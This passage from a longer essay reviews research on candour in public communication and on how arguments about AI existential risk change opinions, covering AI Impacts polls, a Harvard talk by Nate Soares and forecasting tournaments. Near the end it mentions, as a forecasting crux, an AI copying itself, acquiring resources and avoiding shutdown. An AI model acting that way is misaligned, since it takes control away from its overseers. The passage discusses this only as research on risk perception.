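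The researchers then ran an experiment on the live BBC News website in October 2019. Readers saw one of three versions of an article about unemployment, one of which said the rate had risen to an estimated 3.9% "(between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Among the 1,531 who answered questions afterwards, those who had seen the range trusted the figure and the statisticians about as much as other readers. A larger experiment with COVID-19 statistics and 10,519 people gave similar results. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found that a range might slightly lower trust in the number but had no effect on trust in the source.

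Stating uncertainty also reduced trust no more on a contested subject than on others. In the experiment on migration figures, people who disliked immigration trusted the number less to begin with, but adding uncertainty affected them no differently from people who welcomed immigration.

### Admitting what counts against the case

It is easier to admit a margin of error, which doesn't favour either side, than to admit that a vaccine has side effects, which gives people a reason to refuse it.

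In 2021, the political scientist Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues tested how more than 13,000 people, half of them Danes and half Americans, responded to messages about a hypothetical vaccine. Openly negative messages said, for example, that it was less effective or less safe than a flu vaccine, while vague messages called it "sufficiently effective" or its side effects "acceptable", according to Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns in *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*. Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* reports that the openly negative messages made people less willing to take the vaccine but increased their trust in the health authorities. The vague messages also reduced willingness, almost as much as the negative ones in Stedtnitz and colleagues' reading, and they lowered trust and encouraged conspiracy theories.

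The experiments give a strong argument against vagueness, but candour about a vaccine's drawbacks can still make people less willing to take it. Some of that drop is people using what they have learned, because a vaccine that is worse than a flu vaccine is less worth having. Petersen calls this hesitancy "reason-based" and notes that authorities can still explain why taking the vaccine may be a good idea. Someone who wants to educate the public could therefore count the drop as a success, even though it is a loss for anyone trying to meet a vaccination target.

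Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, compared official messages written to persuade with their own rewrites, which were meant to inform. The rewrites covered harms as well as benefits, uncertainties, the quality of the evidence and corrections of likely misunderstandings. In April 2021 they gave one version or the other to 1,959 British adults who hadn't yet had a COVID-19 vaccine. The persuasive version, adapted from the National Health Service's website, called the vaccines "safe and effective" and listed minor side effects without saying how common they were. The balanced version included those frequencies and the results of a typical trial.

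Average trust in the information was 5.28 out of 7 for the persuasive text and 5.39 for the balanced one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Intentions to get vaccinated didn't differ either. But people who started out doubtful trusted the balanced text more, and it made them less angry. Only the most enthusiastic 14% trusted the persuasive text slightly more.

In the second experiment, 1,034 British adults read either a balanced or a persuasive text about whether to build a new nuclear power station. This is closer to the AI case, because people were judging a policy for the whole country instead of a choice about their own bodies. Readers of the balanced text had more trust in the information (4.92 against 4.70) and in the people who had produced it (4.63 against 4.35), but readers of the persuasive text were significantly more supportive of building the plant, whatever they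 had thought of nuclear power before.

Kerr and colleagues didn't ask about support for the plant beforehand, so they couldn't tell whether the persuasive text had raised it or the balanced text had lowered it. They also changed several things at once, so it's hard to know whether the arguments against the plant caused the difference in support. Other researchers have since tested the effect of counterarguments in surveys about AI. Kerr and colleagues took their persuasive text from government policy documents, and a text designed to be as persuasive as possible might have produced a bigger difference.

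### Agreement now or trust later

An advocate might accept losing some support today if candour earned trust that helped later. Petersen recommends openness partly for this reason. He argues that health authorities will need the public's trust when they ask people to get revaccinated, or when the next crisis comes. Most experiments can't test this, because they measure people's attitudes only once and not after later events.

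Stedtnitz and colleagues ran a two-stage experiment on 2,165 British adults in December 2020. Some participants read a single estimate of how safe or effective a hypothetical vaccine was, and others read the same estimate with a range around it. Seeing the range didn't significantly reduce participants' belief in the figures or their willingness to take the vaccine. Everyone then received newer data that were worse than the estimate but just inside the range. People who had seen the range lost less confidence in the vaccine, presumably because the bad news surprised them less.

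This is the best evidence that candour can protect confidence against later bad news, but it covers only a narrow case. The researchers chose a bad result that fell within the range people had already been given. A speaker whose range is too narrow to include the eventual result may get no protection. Both stages took place within a month, and the researchers measured confidence in the vaccine, not in the people describing it.

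Even if candour builds trust, trust may not bring agreement. In surveys, people who trust scientists more are also more willing to follow health advice. Wingen, Posten and Dohle (2025), in *No evidence for causal effects of trust in science on intentions*, tested whether the trust causes the willingness. They showed Germans ten real statements that scientists had made about COVID-19. For one group, eight of the ten had turned out to be correct, and for the other, only two had. In a pretest, this produced a large difference in trust (0.74 standard deviations), but it had no meaningful effect in the study on people's intentions to keep their distance, wash their hands, wear masks or get vaccinated.

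That result weakens Petersen's case but doesn't refute it. A few minutes of reading may change how people answer a question about trust without giving them the confidence that comes from years of dealing with an honest doctor. The researchers also suspected that learning how often scientists had been wrong made people more afraid of the virus, which would have pushed them towards precautions and hidden any effect of lower trust.

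Other recent work doesn't settle the question. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 people hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said that what scientists and politicians told them had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general, and 61% of that group said important information had been missing. But people are often poor judges of what changed their minds, and the survey excluded everyone whom the same messages had reassured. In *Effect of information provision on parental intention toward COVID-19 vaccination for children*, a nationwide experiment, the more effective of two sets of evidence raised the share of parents who trusted information about the vaccine by just one percentage point, from about 20%. Experiments on openness are also scarce. *Conspiracy narratives and vaccine hesitancy*, a 2024 review, found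 12 studies of ways to counter vaccine conspiracy theories, only two of which tested transparent communication.

There is currently stronger evidence that candour reduces immediate support than that it brings a long-term gain, so an advocate who chooses candour must do so partly for other reasons.

### Schneider's double ethical bind

The climate scientist Stephen Schneider faced this choice long before these experiments. During the hot, dry American summer of 1988, news programmes linked the weather to the greenhouse effect, often with very little science. Schneider had argued for years that greenhouse gases could change the climate, and he was pleased that the public had finally noticed. But he worried in a *Climatic Change* editorial, *The Greenhouse Effect and the U.S. Summer of 1988* (Schneider, 1988), that if the next summer was cold and wet, climate scientists would lose the public's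 interest and some of their own credibility.

Schneider described scientists as being in a "double ethical bind". Their loyalty to the scientific method obliges them to mention every doubt, but they also want to prevent harm, which gives them reason to promote concern about the climate. In practice, that means getting into the media, where there is little room for doubts. A twenty-second television item could reach 50 million Americans. He thought that scientists who refused to take part would leave the job to others, who might do it worse.

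He repeated the point to *Discover* magazine in 1989, in a passage that Crooked Timber's *Google and the quote doctors* (2005) reprinted. He said scientists need media attention to win public support, so they have to simplify, dramatise, describe frightening possibilities and "make little mention of any doubts we might have". He added that no formula could solve the double ethical bind, and that each scientist had to decide on the right balance between being effective and being honest, which he hoped "means being both".

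Critics usually left out that last sentence. In 1996 the economist Julian Simon, who thought environmentalists' warnings were wrong, went further in the newsletter of the American Physical Society by attributing to Schneider the words "Scientists should consider stretching the truth". Schneider had never said this, and Simon told the editor so once the issue was in print. In his reply in the same newsletter, Schneider complained that even the corrected quotation distorted his views, because it omitted the ending and the phrase "double ethical bind". He said he was expressing disdain for a media system that forces the choice on people. Times Higher Education's *No grey areas in a green's world* reports a slightly different defence, that the lines about scary scenarios were a tongue-in-cheek caricature.

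The complaint is justified, but restoring the missing words doesn't remove every difficulty. One reader of Crooked Timber saw no substantial difference between the two versions and thought the full one still supported unethical behaviour. That goes too far, since Schneider plainly hoped to avoid dishonesty. But the reader has a point about the word "balance". If scientists have to balance honesty against effectiveness, they are allowed to give up some honesty, and hoping to keep both doesn't settle what they should do when that is impossible.

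Schneider's practical advice was better than the famous passage. He recommended metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty. His favourite was loaded dice, in which greenhouse gases replace some of the cold faces with warm ones. Hot summers become more likely, but nobody can tell from a single hot summer whether the dice are loaded. The metaphor fits into a short interview and keeps the most important caveat. He also advised scientists to back up short statements with articles and books for anyone who wanted details. Most of the audience never gets that far, which is also a weakness of Yudkowsky's plan to link introductions to fuller material. Finally, he wanted scientists to tell audiences that what can happen and how likely it is are scientific questions, while what to do about it is a choice about values.

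The later experiments suggest that the bind is less severe than Schneider feared when honesty means stating uncertainty. On the BBC's website, doing so took four words and did not measurably reduce trust. The bind is more severe when honesty means giving people the case against one's own proposal, as with the nuclear plant. The philosopher Stephen John objects to openness for a different reason: he argues that it can mislead people who have a false picture of how science works.

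### What carries over to AI

A candid speaker on self-improving AI has a harder job than a candid doctor or climate scientist, partly because the experts disagree more. By 1996 Schneider could refer confused readers to the assessments of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, but experts have no equivalent consensus on whether self-improving AI would lead to disaster. Stedtnitz and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, note that people react worst to uncertainty when it comes from disagreement among experts, and a candid speaker on AI has to admit to this kind. Giving a range might not help much either, because AI researchers' estimates of the chance of catastrophe run from almost nothing to near certainty, whereas the BBC's range ran from 3.7% to 4.1%.

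The harm from superintelligence also lies in the future. Van der Bles and colleagues studied uncertainty about facts that already exist, such as how many people are out of work. They warn that uncertainty about the future is different, and that people generally dislike it when making decisions. Nobody can run a trial of superintelligence to count its harms, as researchers do with a vaccine's side effects. The odds people quote are personal judgements, so Schneider's advice to separate subjective probabilities from objective ones applies fully.

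Candour protects a forecaster's credibility only if people can later compare the forecast with what happened. A developer who gives an honest range for economic growth or unemployment in 2030 may benefit when the figures are published. Someone who warns of extinction can't expect that benefit. If the warning comes true, nobody will be left to credit them, and if it doesn't, the public may decide it was a false alarm even if the risk was real.

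The speakers also differ. Most of the experiments used unnamed sources, health authorities or government statisticians, whom the BBC's readers rated 5.28 out of 7 for trustworthiness. Many of the people who explain AI to the public work for companies that sell it, and few Americans trust those companies to make decisions about it. Companies also make vaccines, and *Trust is the common denominator for COVID-19 vaccine acceptance*, a literature review, reports that British respondents considered manufacturers' openness critical to their confidence. But vaccine makers must satisfy a regulator before they can sell a vaccine, and most patients hear about vaccines from a doctor or nurse.

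AI companies might therefore gain more trust from balanced messages than vaccine makers did, since balance impressed doubters most and much of the AI companies' audience is doubtful. But balance could also lose them support, as it may have done for the power station. Campaigners against self-improving AI can learn less from these experiments, because Kerr and colleagues tested only messages in favour of the vaccine and the plant. They suggested that future research should include messages meant to put people off.

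## Giving strangers an argument: a survey of 500 people and an evening at Harvard

The nuclear power experiment did not settle whether including counterarguments in a message reduces support for its case. Two small studies of arguments about AI bear on this question, and their results seem to conflict. In one, strangers read a short argument that AI threatens humanity, followed by objections, and most of those who changed their estimates became less worried. In the other, a Harvard audience heard a similar case with objections, and most of those who changed their estimates became more worried.

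### The AI Impacts polls

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, keeps a wiki of arguments about existential risk. Nathan Young and a colleague had written up ten of them and wondered whether the public would also be unconvinced by the arguments they found weak. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes the four polls they ran on about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main round, and calls the exercise "small and scrappy".

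Each participant first estimated how likely humanity was to go extinct or be "substantially disempowered" because of very advanced AI. They then read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and made the estimate again.

The arguments were only a few sentences long. One of those in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* is that humans dominate other animals because of their superior abilities, that AI will have abilities superior to ours, and that AI will therefore dominate us. Three objections appear below it without replies, including that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but don't seem to have dominated them.

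In the first poll, people often called an argument fairly compelling and then lowered their estimate. Young and his colleague suspected that the objections caused this, so they left the objections out of the second poll and the main one. Estimates then rose overall.

| What people read | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | No change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Argument with objections (40 people) | 7 (17.5%) | 21 (52.5%) | 12 (30%) |
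| Argument alone, main poll (500 people) | 20% | 15% | 65% |

About the same proportion of people became more worried whether or not they read objections, but those who read them were far more likely to become less worried and far less likely to stay at the same level of worry. Even without objections, the arguments had little effect. The average estimate, which was 24% before people read anything, rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

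### Testing whether the shifts were chance

A sign test can show whether a split of 7 against 21 is more lopsided than chance would be likely to produce. It ignores the 12 people who didn't change their estimates, which leaves 28. If reading the text pushed people in neither direction, each of the 28 would be as likely to raise their estimate as to lower it, and we'd expect about 14 of each.

Twenty-eight coin tosses can come out in 2^28 ways, or about 268 million. About 1.68 million of those have seven heads or fewer, which is 0.63%. A split of 21 up and 7 down would have been just as surprising, so we double the figure:

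probability of a split at least this uneven = 2 × 0.63% ≈ 1.3%

That is about one chance in 80. Researchers usually treat anything below 5% as unlikely to be luck, so the drop was probably real.

In the main poll, about 100 of the 500 people (20%) raised their estimates and about 75 (15%) lowered them. If these 175 people had each been equally likely to go up or down, a split at least this uneven would happen about 7% of the time. The published percentages are rounded, so the true counts could be as close as 98 to 77 or as far apart as 102 to 73, and the probability could be anywhere from about 13% to 3%. The main poll therefore gives only weak evidence that the arguments raised anyone's estimate.

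To tell whether the objections made the difference, we have to compare the two groups directly, not just note that one result was below 5% and the other above it. Among people who changed their estimates, 25% of those who saw objections gave a higher estimate, compared with 57% of those who saw none. Chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. But the two groups took part in different polls and weren't assigned at random, so something else about the polls could have contributed.

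### Music, experts and sliders

One of the eleven texts in the polls was a decoy. It was introduced as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but argued only that AI might contribute substantially to making music. People found it the third most compelling of the eleven, but it was the third worst at raising estimates, ahead of two of the real arguments.

People who called the music text compelling may have meant that it made a convincing argument about music, which it did. If so, asking people whether an argument is compelling is a poor way to find out whether it changed their minds about the danger. One participant, for example, gave an argument 4 out of 5 but cut their estimate of the danger from 26% to zero.

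The decoy matters more as a comparison group. The treatment effect is the 1.3-point rise minus any change among people who read about music, and AI Impacts doesn't report that change. Some of the rise may have come from asking people the same alarming question twice.

The argument from expert opinion, which campaigners use constantly, was the worst at raising estimates, probably because its figures were lower than many participants' own. Participants read that typical experts put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at, for example, 0.4% to 5%. Half of the participants had started at 11% or more, so lowering their estimates was a sensible response. An honest campaigner can't fix this by leaving out the numbers and saying only that experts are concerned, because listeners would then probably imagine figures higher than the real ones.

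The arguments that did best were about people using AI to bring about a future that others would find catastrophic, AI speeding up the invention of dangerous technologies, and events moving too fast for humans to control. Arguments about AI as a rival with its own goals came next. This order deserves little weight, because only about 45 people read each text in the main poll. At the overall rates, nine would raise their estimates and seven would lower them, so a few different answers could reverse the balance. The order probably isn't pure noise, though, since the arguments that Young and his colleague had thought weakest did roughly worst.

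The results also depended on whether people typed a number, moved a slider or pressed a button for a range such as 5–25%. People using sliders changed their estimates much more often, in both directions, probably because it's hard to hit the same point twice. People using buttons gave much lower initial estimates. Young suspected that seeing buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable. Since the answer format can shift estimates this much, a 1.3-point change after reading an argument is a weak basis for a campaign.

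### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a public lecture at Harvard by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, summarising the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

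Kestin had collected objections from colleagues and from people who work on AI safety. He asked, for instance, whether language models might be easier to make safe than earlier kinds of AI, because they learn from human writing and so may be better at interpreting human goals. Soares could answer each objection as it came.

The audience answered an anonymous survey on their phones before and after the event. It asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that companies went ahead largely unimpeded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports matched answers from 89 people who took both surveys. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 35 who changed their answers, 29 went up and 6 went down. If increases and decreases were equally likely, a split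 at least this uneven in either direction would occur about once in 8,600 tries, according to a sign test.

The paper's abstract gives the more striking result that the median rose from 50% to 70%. Both figures are correct, but people had to choose between seven ranges, and the middle ones were 20 points wide. The median answer moved up one range, which counts as 20 points even if people changed their minds only slightly. The average gives a better idea of how far the audience moved.

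People who knew least about the subject moved most:

| Familiarity with the arguments beforehand | People | Went up | Went down | Average change, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert (self-described) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The groups had started with similar estimates, so being near the top of the scale already doesn't explain why the experts' estimates didn't rise. The experts may have heard the arguments before. Kestin and Soares suggest that they may also have been better able to appreciate Kestin's objections. But the 20% whose estimates fell were only two people, too few to support much of a theory.

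The evening could have produced the pattern among newcomers either by educating them, since they had the most to learn, or by merely swaying them, since they knew the least and were less able to resist a confident speaker. Kestin and Soares think people genuinely updated, because those who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident in them. But good salesmanship also makes people more confident, so this doesn't show which explanation is right.

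### What the Harvard survey can't establish

The audience had chosen to attend an evening talk about a book whose title says that everyone will die. Before Soares spoke, 93% of them agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Their average estimate of the risk was three times that of AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. A talk that persuades such an audience might not persuade a sceptical one, and might even annoy it.

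There was also no control group. People who spend an hour thinking about human extinction in a crowded hall may raise their estimates whatever the speaker says. The organisers could have surveyed a random half of the audience only before the talk and the other half only afterwards, so that nobody answered the same question twice. But isolating the effect of Soares's arguments would require a second audience that heard something else.

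Soares was the speaker and co-wrote both the book under discussion and the study, and Kestin ran the conversation. They had an interest in the result, which makes it more important that other people repeat the study. Their interest isn't a reason to think they misreported anything, and much of their wording came from earlier surveys.

The missing answers are a smaller problem. Forty people completed the first survey but not the second, and some may have left unimpressed. Even if none of the 40 changed their minds, the average rise across all 129 would have been more than four points. Nobody surveyed the audience again, so how much of the rise remained a week later is unknown.

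### Why objections seemed to matter in one study and not the other

The simplest explanation is that Soares answered the objections, while those in the AI Impacts polls went unanswered. Older research on persuasion supports this. In *Persuasive Success and Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002), the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe reports pooled results from experiments that compared one-sided messages with two-sided ones, which also state the main counterarguments. Two-sided messages were more persuasive than one-sided ones when they tried to refute the counterarguments (a correlation of 0.08 across 42 studies), and less persuasive when they mentioned counterarguments without refuting them (−0.05 across 65 studies).

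The effects are in the same direction as those in the two AI studies, but they differ in size. A correlation of −0.05 is roughly the difference between persuading 47.5% of people and persuading 52.5%. In the AI Impacts polls, 15% of people lowered their estimates when no objections were included, and 52.5% did when they were. Either unanswered objections damage arguments about AI far more than they damage most others, or something else contributed to the difference.

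Arguments about AI may really be more vulnerable. Most people have heard few arguments on either side, so an objection about elephants and beetles may be new to them. Someone who reads one short argument and then three decent objections has learned more against the claim than for it, and may be right to lower their estimate. One reader of the AI Impacts results nevertheless found it embarrassing for humanity that a few counterarguments could reverse the effect. The same reader proposed following each objection with a reply. That would be a better test, but it would also change who gets the last word, which could itself have an effect.

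Demand effects are another possible explanation. Everyone at the Harvard event knew which answer Soares would like, and although the survey was anonymous, Kestin and Soares accept that social pressure may have raised the figures. In the AI Impacts polls, people who read a page that ended with objections may have taken the opposite hint. The desire to please can't have been very strong in the main poll, though, because 65% of participants repeated their original answer after reading an argument that was plainly meant to raise it.

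An hour with a live speaker may have more effect than a paragraph on a screen, but a public debate in Canada suggests that a live event isn't enough to make people more worried. At the Munk Debates in June 2023, Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued that AI research poses an existential threat, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it doesn't. According to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, 67% of the audience began on the worried side. Global Nerdy reports that the sceptics had gained 4% of the vote by the end, while The Hub's *AI poses an existential threat, according to Munk Debates crowd* (2023) reports that 3% changed their opinions.

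That shift is too small to mean much, but it is not a rise. Both audiences heard two sides, but only the Munk Debate gave the sceptics a chance to answer back. There, two well-known scientists made the best case they could against worrying. At Harvard, a moderator raised objections and an advocate replied to them.

Noise alone can't easily explain the difference between the two studies, because both splits were so lopsided. But the studies also differ in audience, length, setting and wording, so we can't tell how much of the contrast came from answering the objections. I'd guess a good part of it did. A proper test would randomly assign people to read the argument alone, the argument with objections, the argument with objections and replies, or the text about music. To learn what the live exchange adds, some groups could discuss the argument instead of reading it. *Just the Facts* (2026)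 uses this sort of design to study conversations with an AI about conspiracy theories. Some participants get a single message instead of a conversation, and others chat about an unrelated subject, such as cats versus dogs.

### Whether answering objections is honest

If O'Keefe's averages hold for AI, an advocate loses little by being open. *Persuasive Success and Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* argues that good conduct in argument seldom conflicts with persuading people. Messages were slightly more persuasive when they stated their conclusion plainly, named their sources and spelled out their reasoning. People who paid closer attention to a message also became more sensitive to the quality of its arguments.

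Candour is difficult for an advocate who knows of a serious objection and has no good answer to it. Someone who wants to build self-improving AI may have no convincing reply to the worry that nobody knows how to control it, and someone who wants to stop it may have none to the point that forecasters have no record of success with events this strange. Candour requires them to admit this, but messages that raised an objection without answering it did worse than messages that mentioned no objections.

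O'Keefe's finding also doesn't distinguish replies to serious objections from replies to weak ones. He counted any message that attacked the opposing arguments as refutational, so a speaker could in principle get the benefit by choosing only weak objections to answer. The speaker would then seem candid without being so. Kestin's practice of collecting objections from other people is a partial safeguard, and inviting an opponent is a better one.

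The choice of format usually makes little difference to how well a message persuades. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 design choices, including whether to use one-sided or two-sided messages. The typical difference between the better and the worse option was a correlation of about 0.10, and the option that was better on average could easily turn out worse the next time. These studies compared versions of a message with each other, so the small differences don't mean that messages fail to persuade.

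### Experiments with a control group

Larger experiments show more clearly that reading about AI can change opinions. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three randomised experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw headlines about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none.

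The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. An increase of 0.25 is equivalent to one reader in four moving up one step. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence for the common criticism that such warnings distract people from harms AI is already causing, such as the spread of bias and misinformation. People still rated those harms as more likely than a catastrophe.

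The headlines these participants read contained hardly any argument. Repeating that a danger exists may therefore be enough to raise people's estimates for a few minutes, so a campaigner who sees estimates rise after people read a carefully reasoned article can't assume that the reasoning caused the rise.

A longer text can have a larger effect. In May 2024, researchers at Georgia State University randomly assigned about 3,000 Americans to read a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits, a similar one on its risks, or only a short definition of AI. Both articles covered everyday matters such as health care, education and public safety. On a seven-point scale, the article on benefits raised support for developing AI by 0.24 points, and the article on risks lowered it by 0.67. Only the article on risks affected support for federal regulation, raising it by 0.21.

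If that difference is typical, people who want to build self-improving AI will have a harder time persuading the public, since bad news moved opinion almost three times as far as good news. But the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article, so its impatient members stayed in, which could have distorted the comparison. Each article also gave only one side, so the experiment can't show what happens when people hear both.

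Studies without a control group can make texts look much more persuasive. Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, gave 100 people one of four short texts about catastrophic risks and asked whether it had changed their level of concern. After about three minutes of reading, 79% said they were more concerned. In the main AI Impacts poll, only 20% raised their estimates. The texts were different, but so were the questions. Wilson asked people to report the change themselves, straight after reading something obviously meant to worry them. That is easier than raising an estimate you gave a few minutes earlier, especially when a friend is asking, and 20 of the 100 were Wilson's friends and family. He found no significant difference between the four texts.

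Experts seem harder to persuade. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI researchers and engineers and randomly assigned them to read one of four passages, including a news story that didn't mention existential risk. Their views shifted slightly towards concern, but not enough to rule out chance. By that stage 87 people remained, about 22 per passage, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. Still, the result is consistent with the evening at Harvard, where none of the ten self-described experts became more worried.

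It also counts against the hope that explanation alone will settle the matter. Field found that experts who knew less about AI safety research tended to be less worried, and suggested that unfamiliarity might explain some of their scepticism. This explanation is the deficit model again, but worry may also lead people to read the research, and briefly presenting the arguments didn't noticeably change anyone's mind.

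Further trials are under way. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, which Cornell's research ethics office approved in June 2026, is a planned survey of 1,500 people, with 250 in each main group. On a yes-or-no question, chance alone can shift the difference between two groups of that size by about nine points, so the trial could detect a large effect but might easily miss one as small as those in the AI Impacts polls.

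### What people say when they disagree

Many people who aren't worried about AI have a different objection, although most of these studies assume they haven't heard or accepted the argument that it could be catastrophic. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* notes that 59% of Americans in an earlier survey agreed with the statement. Rethink Priorities then asked a new sample for their reasons and sorted the answers of those who disagreed.

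The most common reason, which 36% of them gave, was that other problems mattered more. About 23% said that AI wouldn't cause extinction, and 22% said that it wasn't a threat yet. Only about 9% said that humans would keep AI under control, and 3% dismissed the idea as science fiction. Younger people were more likely than older people to put other problems first (43% compared with 28%), and many respondents mentioned climate change.

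Rethink Priorities acknowledges that people don't always know why they disagree with something, and the statement itself invited them to compare AI with nuclear war. But if the reasons people gave are even roughly right, a better argument that AI could kill everyone would not answer the most common objection, which is about salience. To answer it, an advocate would have to argue about how soon the danger might arrive and what can be done about it now, which is hard to fit into a paragraph.

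## Long discussion: a forecasting tournament and citizens' deliberations

In most of the experiments so far, people had a few minutes with an argument, and even the Harvard audience had only about an hour. Perhaps people need much longer to change their minds about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to predict events more accurately, gave 169 people about four months in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022, and offered them money to persuade one another.

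### How the tournament worked

About half of the participants were superforecasters, people who had predicted elections, prices and protests unusually well in earlier research. The others were experts on threats such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI, including about 30 on AI. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the procedure to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could revise their forecasts. Next the institute merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. Finally, each team read what the other teams had predicted.

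Paying people for accurate forecasts about 2100 is difficult because nobody will know the answers for decades, and nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction. The institute instead gave cash to the people whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most useful. For forecasts beyond 2030, it also rewarded participants for correctly guessing what others would predict, according to a summary of the AI results that Hadshar wrote with the institute. This gave participants a reason to understand the other side's views, though they could predict those views without moving towards them.

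### What four months changed

The question about AI was whether it would cause human extinction by 2100, or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. These are the median answers:

| | Before discussion | At the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 6% | 3% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 5.5 | 2.6 |
| Experts' estimate as a multiple of superforecasters' | 12 | 8 |

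The gap in percentage points halved because the experts' median fell. The superforecasters began far below the experts and ended slightly lower still, so if anyone was persuasive, it was the less worried participants. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that news about AI safety during those months might also have reassured the experts. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noted that 51% of the experts left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If the more worried experts were more likely to leave, the experts' median could have fallen without anyone changing their mind. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) concluded in the journal version, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, that neither side had materially moved the other.

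Some participants blamed the format. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters, who thought the organisers had spread the persuasion too thinly over 59 questions. His main success was with someone who found it mysterious how an AI could understand causality. McCluskey pointed them to Judea Pearl's mathematical theory of cause and effect, and they came to think the problem might be solvable. He suspected that this person had similar doubts that the two never discussed. Another participant remembered waiting more than a week for feedback from a dozen mostly anonymous users, by which time he had forgotten what he'd written.

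These are reasonable complaints, and they leave open the possibility that a better discussion would have worked.

### Eight weeks on one question

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with a single question and far fewer people. It used an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks with 11 experts who were worried about AI. They read background material, argued online and held video calls. The typical sceptic put in 80 hours and the typical worried participant 31.

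The question this time was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity wouldn't recover. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI after the release of GPT-4, rather than because of anything a sceptic had told them.

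It's hard to attribute this to misunderstanding, because the two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, both during the project and in surveys afterwards. If the deficit model were right about AI, people who had learned the other side's case this thoroughly should have changed their views more than they did.

The result is weaker evidence about the general public. The institute picked these people because they disagreed strongly, and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, helped to find the worried ones. People who already have a worked-out position and know they are there to represent it are among the hardest to persuade.

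### The disagreements that mattered

The participants looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their forecasts, and mostly chose ones that would be settled by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

A crux is worth little to someone who is already sure of the answer. The sceptics gave this finding a chance of about 1%, and said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. A consistent forecaster's present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they would hold after each answer, weighted by how likely each answer is:

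0.1% = (1% × 1%) + (99% × estimate if METR finds nothing)

The missing estimate is about 0.09%. A sceptic with these numbers would become ten times as worried if the unlikely finding were made, but would hardly change their view if it were not, as they expected. The worried group would become less worried if years went by without such a finding. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that resolving this crux would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant from 22.7 points to 21.5.

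Most of the disagreement was therefore about what would happen after 2030. The groups differed on how long it would take for AI to far surpass humans in everything relevant, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for a very advanced AI, and how well society would respond to the danger. They largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%.

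Much of the dispute was about speed. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the worried group gave a median answer of 2045 and the sceptics gave 2450. The sceptics saw a 30% chance of extinction or another severe outcome, such as AI halving the population, within the next thousand years, and the worried group saw a 40% chance.

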